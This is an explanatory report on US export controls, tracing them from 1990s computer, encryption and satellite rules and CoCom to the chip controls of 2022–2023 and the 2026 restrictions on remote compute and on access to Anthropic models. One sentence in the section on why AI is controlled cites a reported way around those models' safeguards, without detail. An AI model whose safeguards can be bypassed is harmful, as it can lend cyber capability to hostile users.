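# How Export Controls Widen: From Semiconductors to Advanced AI Models

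## What do export controls do, and which parts of AI can they reach?

An export control is a law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreign places or people. States have long applied such laws to weapons. They also apply them to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and advanced computer chips are now the best-known example. In the United States, the State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. Earlier statutes lapsed so often that presidents ran the system on emergency powers for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research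 Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. By late 2026, the controls also covered rented computing power and, in one case, the use of a finished AI model.

### From shipment to licence

BIS's *Part 732* lists five facts an exporter has to establish: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing or shipping for a weapons project.

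An item must first fall within the regulations' jurisdiction, which is broad. BIS's *Part 734* covers everything inside the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content (usually 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned countries). It also covers some foreign goods made with American technology. The regulations mostly don't cover published information and software, provided anyone can obtain and share them without restriction.

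Most items subject to the EAR need no licence for most destinations. To check whether an item needs one, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. Gravity meters, for instance, have the code 6A007 and three reasons: national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons. If the chart has an X where the destination meets one of the item's reasons, the export needs a licence unless an exception applies. A few entries list the destinations that need a licence, so the exporter doesn't need the chart. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list get the code EAR99, and usually need no licence unless the destination, buyer or purpose is restricted.

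Commerce has nine days after receiving an application to decide it, request more information or refer it. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a department that does not respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Disputes go through three levels of committee and can end with the President. An applicant who loses may appeal, sometimes on the ground of foreign availability, which means that refusing the licence achieves little because the buyer can easily get a comparable product from a non-American supplier.

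The effect of a licence requirement depends on the licence review policy, which sets how officials treat a class of applications. Officials refuse nearly all applications under a presumption of denial, but weigh each sale under case-by-case review. A change in policy can therefore make a practically banned chip sellable, even though it still needs a licence. This happened in January 2026, when BIS changed the policy for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes.

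### The main instruments

List-based controls, including those on AI chips, apply to the item itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies the relevant entries as 3A090 and 4A090, which apply to items above set performance thresholds. An exporter can tell from a data sheet whether an item is covered.

End-use and end-user controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods or who the buyer is, so they can cover goods that are not on any control list. BIS's *Part 744* bars unlicensed exports for defined nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities, so an ordinary industrial pump may need a licence if the customer is building missiles. Exporters therefore have to know something about their customers. Ignorance is a limited defence, because an exporter who is aware that a prohibited use is highly probable, or who wilfully avoids the facts,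 legally counts as knowing.

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, and officials generally presume denial, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Broadened with New 50 Percent Rule*. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, BIS can list an organisation only if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the organisation acts against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS cannot list US persons under this rule. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, listed in 2019, is the most prominent case.

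Huawei also prompted the best-known use of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan with no American parts can still fall under the EAR if essential machines in the factory are themselves products of specified US technology. In August 2020, BIS created a version of the rule for transactions involving Huawei, according to Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items*. BIS could use the same wording for other listed companies.

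A deemed export can happen without anything leaving the United States. If a chip designer in California shows controlled technical files to an engineer with Chinese citizenship and no US residence rights, the law treats that as an export to China. Discussing controlled technology with the engineer can also count. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. In 2019, BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications, about 4 percent of all its licence applications. Some 44 percent of the deemed-export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

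Finally, BIS can send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires it to get a licence for named items. The letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking, and violating it carries the same penalties as violating any other licence requirement (BIS, 2024). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one such letter, dated 12 June 2026, required the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models.

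### Why control AI at all?

The oldest reason for these controls is military use. Armed forces can use AI for intelligence analysis, targeting and weapons design, and it runs on the same chips as commercial services. Cyber capability has become a separate concern, because a model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers find them. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the administration restricted the Anthropic models after concluding that their cyber skills, together with a reported way around their safeguards, could pose a national security risk in foreign hands.

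A third reason for export controls is to keep a lead in AI. American Action Forum argues that China has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, which leaves computing power as one of the few scarce inputs that the United States and its allies can withhold. This reason supports much broader controls than the other two. Officials worried about a particular army or hacking group can look for that user and allow other sales, but slowing a rival country's whole AI industry means restricting sales to harmless customers there too.

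Few officials want a complete ban on American AI abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the next administration declined to enforce, allowed exports of chips and models to buyers who accepted security conditions while keeping the technology from malicious actors, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Export controls on AI have had this double purpose for some time, which helps explain their many exceptions.

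### Where a government can intervene

A government can try to stop AI capability at any of several stages before it reaches a user. The later the stage, the less there is to inspect at a border and the more the government depends on companies for inspection.

**Chipmaking tools** are among the easiest exported goods to see, because they are machines, often very large, and their sale is followed by spare parts and visits from technicians. Five companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the market, and American Action Forum puts the combined American, European and Japanese share of the value added at 89 percent. The United States accounts for only 41 percent, so it needs either allied cooperation or the foreign direct product rule to control tools made abroad.

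**Chips** are physical too, but small, numerous and easy to resell. Their supply is even more concentrated than that of tools. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by American Action Forum. Ansari gives the usual case for controlling computing power instead of data or algorithms: it is detectable, because large training runs need a lot of electricity and equipment; excludable, because a seller can refuse a buyer; and quantifiable. These reasons apply best before the sale. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to check afterwards how a buyer uses a chip or whether it has been diverted through a third country.

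**Remote access to compute.** A customer can rent chips in another country's data centre, send code and data to it, and receive the results, which may include a newly trained model. No hardware moves, so customs officials have nothing to inspect, but the data centre operator can see a good deal of the activity. Cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours used and the power drawn. In cooperative settings, classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job among several providers.

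Export controls were slow to cover rented computing power. According to the essay *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, Commerce advised in 2009 that the controls did not cover supplying computing power if the customer was not sent controlled software or technology. The rule of November 2026 instead requires a licence for the chips themselves when a data centre uses them to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

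**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who holds them can run a copy. Because weights are stored as a file, a thief or a licensed customer can take a copy abroad while the original stays where it was. A government may therefore learn of the transfer late or never, and usually from the developer. The existing rules for software focus on whether the recipient can read the file. Under BIS regulations, sending unclassified software abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end and meets certain other conditions. Knowingly providing the decryption key requires the same permission as providing the software. Open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download, may fall outside the EAR altogether under the exemption for published material, and no authority can recall the copies.

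**API access.** Most people use advanced models over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a connection that carries a prompt to the developer's servers and an answer back. The model's weights stay on those servers. The developer can log each request and close an account at once, which makes this the easiest channel to shut. Blocking only foreign users is much harder, because the developer cannot tell a user's nationality from an account. When the June letter arrived, Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not quickly identify the foreign ones.

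Whether a model's answer counts as an export is unsettled. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. This moves some of the model's capability abroad without the weights leaving the country.

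### Five ways a control can widen or loosen

"Tightening" is too vague a word for changes this different, and it helps to separate five dimensions.

At their simplest, export controls set which products need a licence and for which countries. They can also depend on who receives the product, so a rule can apply to a company outside its home country. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the chip licence requirement applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies even when they operate elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Quartz (2026) describes uncertainty over whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia without the required licences.

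Activities are what people do with or around an item. A control that first applies to shipping chips may expand to cover servicing machines, advising factories or renting out servers.

The last dimension, legal form, covers the instrument a government uses and the terms on which it grants permission. A published rule binds everyone and usually invites comment, but a government can also bind a single company overnight by sending it a letter. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the June letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Acting this way lets officials restrict a new product long before they could write a rule about it. Legal form also includes licence review policy, which can open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods.

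A single package of rules often changes export controls in several ways at once. In October 2023 BIS added more types of chipmaking equipment (items) and extended the equipment controls beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries (destinations). It also revised the limits on Americans' support for advanced Chinese chipmaking (activities), partly to avoid unintended effects, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A package can also loosen legal limits on sales while adding restrictions on activities. The January 2026 policy made H200 sales to China possible but required the Chinese recipients to screen their own customers, including anyone renting the chips remotely, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.

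Since 2022, American controls on AI have mostly widened, along all five dimensions. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes several rounds of expansion. The reversals that followed include the abandonment of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and the easing of restrictions on chip sales to China that President Trump announced that December.

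## How did earlier controls on computers, encryption and satellites change over time?

The United States and its allies restricted exports of computers, encryption software and satellites for decades before anyone proposed restricting AI. Most of these controls were eventually relaxed, some after becoming much stricter.

### CoCom and its successor

At the start of the Cold War, the United States wanted to keep strategic goods from the Communist countries, and it needed other Western suppliers to do the same. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members and later grew to 17. It was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish violations. Members made decisions unanimously and enforced them through their own laws, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979),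 a study for the US Congress.

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for dual-use industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods on it to Communist countries without the group's permission. They could sell other goods on the list in limited quantities, or if they monitored how the buyer used them. Members reviewed the lists every few years, and any member could propose additions or deletions.

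The lists were secret, but outside researchers estimated their length from published national lists and interviews. They counted 86 embargoed items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, 118 in July 1958 and about 150 in the 1970s. Item counts are a crude measure, since one entry may cover a single machine or a whole class of them. The list grew during the Korean War and shrank after it, when European members wanted more trade with the East. American leverage was also fading. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

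A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception. Its government took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could block it. Most requests succeeded. In 1977, members rejected only 31 of 1,087 cases, and the United States objected in 30 of those. American firms also made many of the requests, because they led the world in computers, which accounted for most of the value of approved exceptions. Allied officials complained that the United States took far longer than the allowed 18 days to decide, and some suspected it of delaying European sales to help American companies.

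The best-known violation of CoCom's rules involved machines for cutting submarine propellers. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), a spy ring in the US Navy had warned Moscow that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation then approached a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines that could cut along nine axes at once, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them. The export papers described simpler two-axis machines for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and no Japanese inspector questioned them.

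The contract was worth $17 million, according to the Christian Science Monitor. When the affair became public in 1987, a Pentagon official estimated that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on submarine detection to make up for it. Another estimate was just over $10 billion, and Japan disputed the American view of the damage. These estimates are hard to check, partly because the Soviet navy was also making its submarines quieter on its own.

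A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, and Japan doubled the number of investigators monitoring sensitive exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba. American electronics firms that relied on the company then lobbied against the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*, and the 1988 trade law contained narrower sanctions.

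Toshiba Machine was one of several offenders. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). In January 1988, CoCom's members agreed to enforce the rules more strictly and to shorten the control list (Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*). A shorter list was easier to police, and allies were more willing to defend it.

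The collapse of Communist rule in Eastern Europe made much larger cuts possible. A minister told the British Parliament that in June 1990 members had accepted a British proposal for a "core list" of essential items, deleted 30 entries at once and eased the rules for computers, machine tools and telecommunications (Hansard (1990)). In May 1991, the White House announced a 50 percent cut, on top of a 33 percent cut the year before, because it said the strategic situation had changed and some of the technologies had spread quickly (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991)).

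CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia and several other former targets of the embargo. Members still agree on common lists, but each decides for itself what to license. CoCom members could veto one another's sales, whereas a Wassenaar member may sell what another has refused to sell, a practice called undercutting. Its only obligation is to notify the other members within 60 days if the goods are sensitive and essentially the same as those refused. The United States proposed a ban on undercutting in 1999, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006).

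According to *Wassenaar Failure*, a column in the trade magazine American Machinist, the United States refused nearly half of licence applications to sell machine tools to Chinese customers in the mid to late 1990s, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The column represented an industry that wanted looser rules. Wassenaar rules did not stop one member from approving sales that another would refuse.

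Wassenaar has also been slow to add controls. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a new or revised control takes three years on average. Any member, including Russia, can block a proposal, so in 2024 the United States and some allies began coordinating new controls without Russia.

### High-performance computers

The American computer controls of the 1990s relied on a performance number, as the chip controls have since 2022. Regulators rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence for machines above a threshold. The system was simple at first. Before the 1990s there were few supercomputers, American firms made almost all of them, and they ran at a few hundred MTOPS at most, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin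 and Fergusson, 2006).

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while Iran, North Korea and a few others could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where military buyers at first faced a lower threshold than civilian ones. The thresholds then rose quickly:

| Date | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Applied to |
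|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | Third tier |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military | Third tier |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 civilian | Third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Third tier, all buyers |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | Third tier |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | Third tier |

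The threshold had risen almost a thousandfold in ten years, mainly because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. By 2004 a typical new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which would have made it a supercomputer under the 1992 rule. Many desktops would also have exceeded the 1996 limit for Chinese civilian buyers. Intel's Itanium processor, a new server chip at the time of the 2002 change, was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a server with 32 of them came close to 190,000.

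Older computers remained just as useful to weapons designers after faster ones appeared. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. From 2002, China could buy a computer almost 200 times as powerful without a licence.

Buyers could also link small computers together, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the whole system ineffective because of this. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, at a time when the threshold for a single machine was 28,000. One such cluster was in a research centre in India, a third-tier country. But clusters weren't a perfect substitute. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory said clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the operators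 had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS shows that controls could be loosened on weak evidence. By law the President had to tell Congress whether foreign suppliers offered comparable machines, what military uses the machines had and how those uses would affect national security. The administration said ten companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making them. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability, because industry had "made its case informally". The administration left the law's other two questions largely unanswered. Defense officials told GAO that the new level was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on the military applications such computers could run.

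The State Department accepted some of these criticisms but defended the decision, arguing that clustering had made computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that clusters did not match a purpose-built machine. GAO had the stronger argument about the evidence for that increase, but the State Department was closer to the truth about the general trend, since a desktop bought two years later could exceed limits that had applied to China in the late 1990s.

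The United States also loosened its controls before its allies did. Other Wassenaar members kept their threshold at 28,000 MTOPS, which left American exporters with fewer restrictions than their competitors. The allies agreed to raise the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, and the United States updated its own control list to match a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

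Congress, however, tightened controls in 1997. Russia had obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre although the United States had refused to license such sales, and a Sun Microsystems computer had turned up at a Chinese military research institute. Congress required exporters to give notice before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries, and it required officials to check on the machines after delivery. China decided when American inspectors could visit, and by January 2002 about 700 checks were overdue, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

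In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls, but the 1997 law obliged him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements. Wassenaar members agreed on a new performance measure in December 2005, though some critics had already concluded that no single number could describe a computer cluster.

### Encryption

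Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed State Department licences. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

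The 40-bit limit on exported encryption was meant to let intelligence agencies read foreign messages, but it also weakened protection for everyone else. Netscape sold its web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and 40-bit encryption abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the foreign version in eight days, using borrowed time on about 120 workstations and some larger computers.

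In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The new rules let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. Many customers and software firms disliked key recovery, and faster computers soon made permission to export 56-bit products less valuable. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. By the end of that year the government had dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

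Several people challenged the encryption controls in court. The State Department had let Philip Karn export a book that contained encryption code, but refused permission for a disk containing the same code. Karn sued and lost in the trial court in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the constitution's free speech guarantee protects source code. None of these cases settled whether the government could require a licence to publish code, and the issue has come up again with open-weight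 AI models.

Commercial pressure probably mattered more than the lawsuits. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. American software companies were losing sales, and a majority of the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill to lift most of the controls. The FBI and the intelligence agencies continued to object.

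In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed exports of retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Encryption stayed on the control list, but most exporters no longer had to wait for individual licences.

### Satellites and GPS

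Controls on communications satellites also tightened in these years. American companies had been launching satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, and by the end of 1996 the Clinton administration had moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser rules. In February of that year, however, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral had crashed just after lift-off. Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, were later accused of giving China useful rocket technology while helping to explain launch failures. The House set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate.

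Before the committee published its report, Congress passed a defence law in October 1998 that put the satellites back on the munitions list, along with their parts, from March 1999. The owner of a European satellite with even one controlled American component now needed State Department permission to launch it from China. This gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. The French-Italian company now called Thales Alenia Space designed satellites without controlled American components, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007.

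American manufacturers blamed the 1999 change for a large loss of business. According to a widely repeated figure, which *The Economist* printed in 2008, their share of the commercial satellite market averaged 83 percent before 1999 and fell to 50 percent afterwards. According to another popular figure, it fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The figures differ so much partly because they use different years and definitions of the market. A handful of contracts can also change the percentages substantially, because the market has only a few dozen orders a year.

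Neither figure isolates the effect of the law. The second begins four years before the change, so it includes losses from years when the rules were loosening. Satellite orders also fell after the telecommunications crash of 2000, and European manufacturers were improving and had support from their own governments. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' lobby, estimated in 2012 that American firms had lost $21 billion in revenue over a decade, but it had an interest in a high number. The law very likely reduced American firms' sales, especially of components, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the decline.

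Because Congress had put satellites on the munitions list by statute, the President could not take them off. Congress restored that power in January 2013, after the Defense and State departments advised that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control. The new rules took effect in 2014. They made sales to allies much easier but kept the ban on exports to China, the original target of the 1999 law.

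The US military controlled the Global Positioning System (GPS) through the signal rather than through licences. Anyone with a receiver can use the signal, but until May 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian version less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, and it could deny the signal to a region in wartime. The European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, in 1999, partly because Europe did not want to depend on a foreign military.

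President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals in 2000, but Washington could have restored them at any time, so European governments still feared losing GPS. They also hoped that Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, would bring jobs and contracts to Europe's space industry. They approved it in March 2002 over American objections. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add the errors. By then Europe was committed to Galileo, which began service in 2016.

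### When the controls shrank

Controls were loosened most readily when buyers could get an adequate substitute from a foreign supplier or in ordinary consumer products. This led to looser controls on computers and encryption, even though both still had military uses. But Congress still regarded China as a threat and did not want American firms to supply it with satellites, regardless of what other countries sold. CoCom made the deepest cuts to its controls only when the Soviet threat seemed to be disappearing.

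How quickly controls were loosened also depended on who could change the rules. Presidents raised the computer threshold seven times between 1993 and 2002, in the later cases after notifying Congress. Loosening satellite controls required a new law, which took almost 14 years. Industry lobbied for looser rules in all these cases but succeeded sooner where officials could act on their own. For computers, it succeeded without showing that the exports were safe.

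## How did US chip controls on China grow between 2015 and 2024?

By 2015, the computer thresholds of the 1990s had risen so far that most Chinese buyers could get Intel's best server processors without a licence. The United States then began restricting such chips again, first for particular buyers it named and, from 2022, through performance limits for the whole of China.

### Named buyers

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied for one, but the department refused. The processors were meant for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, which China's National University of Defense Technology had built.

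In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the university had used American processors and circuit boards in two supercomputers that officials believed were being used for work on nuclear explosives. The listing did not hold Chinese supercomputing back for long. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors, became the world's fastest supercomputer.

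In April 2018 BIS used a harsher instrument, a denial order, against the telecommunications company ZTE. ZTE had admitted the year before to shipping American equipment to Iran. BIS found that ZTE had since lied about punishing the employees responsible, and banned anyone from supplying the company with items subject to the EAR. The ban was to last seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, saying too many Chinese jobs were at risk. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

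In October 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company about to start making memory chips, for reasons that had little to do with sanctions or weapons. The American manufacturer Micron had accused it of using stolen designs. BIS said Fujian Jinhua's output would threaten the survival of American companies that supplied memory chips for military systems. The listing applied to everything subject to the EAR, including the machines in its unfinished factory, and the company could not start mass production as planned. An American judge acquitted it of criminal charges in 2024, but it stayed on the list.

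### Factories outside the United States

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in May 2019, citing an American indictment that accused Huawei of violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation. Sellers now needed a licence to send Huawei anything subject to the EAR. Many of Huawei's most important chips fell outside the EAR because Huawei designed them itself and the Taiwanese company TSMC made them with too little American content.

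In May 2020 BIS changed the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC could no longer make Huawei's chips without a licence because, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains, it relied heavily on such equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. In August BIS removed the design condition, which extended the rule to almost any advanced chip that a seller knew was going to Huawei. BIS said Huawei had been using foreign factories to get around the 2019 listing.

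The United States next restricted sales to China's largest chip manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). In September 2020 BIS told some of SMIC's American suppliers by letter that they needed licences because the Chinese military might benefit from their products. In December it put SMIC on the Entity List, citing evidence of links between SMIC and China's military industry. Officials would presume denial only for items needed specifically to make chips of the 10-nanometre generation or more advanced. They would consider other sales case by case, so SMIC could keep buying equipment for older kinds of chips.

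BIS also kept listing supercomputer developers, adding five in June 2019 for their military ties and their work on exascale machines, which perform a billion billion calculations per second. In April 2021 it added seven more, including the chip designer Phytium. But a list of names only works if officials can identify the buyers that matter and sellers can recognise them.

### From two letters to a general rule

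On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia (company filing quoted in WorldECR, *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*, 2022). AI companies use both chips to train models. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, received a similar letter that affected its MI250 chip. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales.

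These were is-informed letters, which BIS rarely used, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022). Their legal basis was a rule on military users in China, Russia and four other countries. The government said the chips might go to the Chinese or Russian military, but the letters applied to civilian customers too.

The letter to Nvidia also required a licence for any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. Six weeks later, on 7 October, BIS released a rule with a similar two-part test, using numerical thresholds that applied to every manufacturer. The chip controls took effect on 21 October.

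The rule extended the letters' restrictions from two companies to everyone who sold such chips to China, including foreign manufacturers that used American technology. It also covered computers containing the chips, and license applications faced a presumption of denial. Because the rule applied to civilian as well as military customers, sellers didn't have to determine where in China their products would end up. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research, had made this too hard to tell.

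The official reasons were broader than those for the earlier listings. BIS said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. The rest of the rule dealt with other ways for China to get the same computing power:

- **Supercomputers.** Sellers needed a licence for a wide range of items if they knew that the items were for a Chinese supercomputer. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet.
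- **Listed organisations.** A new foreign direct product rule applied to 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres, Phytium and the facial-recognition company SenseTime.
- **Chip factories.** BIS added some advanced chipmaking machines to the control list. It also required a licence for anything subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if the seller knew that it was for a Chinese factory making advanced chips.
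- **American workers.** US citizens and residents needed a licence to help such factories, even when the goods involved were entirely foreign.

BIS invited comments only after issuing the rule. It later said a six-month delay would have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment and parts. Exporters had little time to prepare. They had sent in more than 100 written questions by the time Kendler (2022), the BIS official responsible for export administration, held a public briefing that month.

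### How the performance test works

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. A chip can do more of these operations per second if each number has fewer bits, so a simple count would favour chips that work with shorter numbers. The 2022 rule corrected for this by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length of the numbers in bits. BIS later named the result "total processing performance", or TPP. The 2023 version of the formula is:

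TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so anyone using the operations figure from a data sheet doesn't need to double it again.

Nvidia advertised the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992. The chip was twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 624 times 8 gives the same result. Nvidia also published figures twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the test excludes those figures.

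The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that both had a score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a connection speed of exactly 600. Connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep sharing their results.

Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, with the same processing performance but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The slower connection took it below the second threshold, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. Nvidia did the same with the H100 to make the H800. These sales were legal but undermined the rule's purpose. BIS concluded in 2023 that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as controlled ones for training AI models.

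### The October 2023 rule

BIS announced its revision on 17 October 2023 and dropped the connection-speed test. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip for data centres needs a full licence if it meets either of two conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

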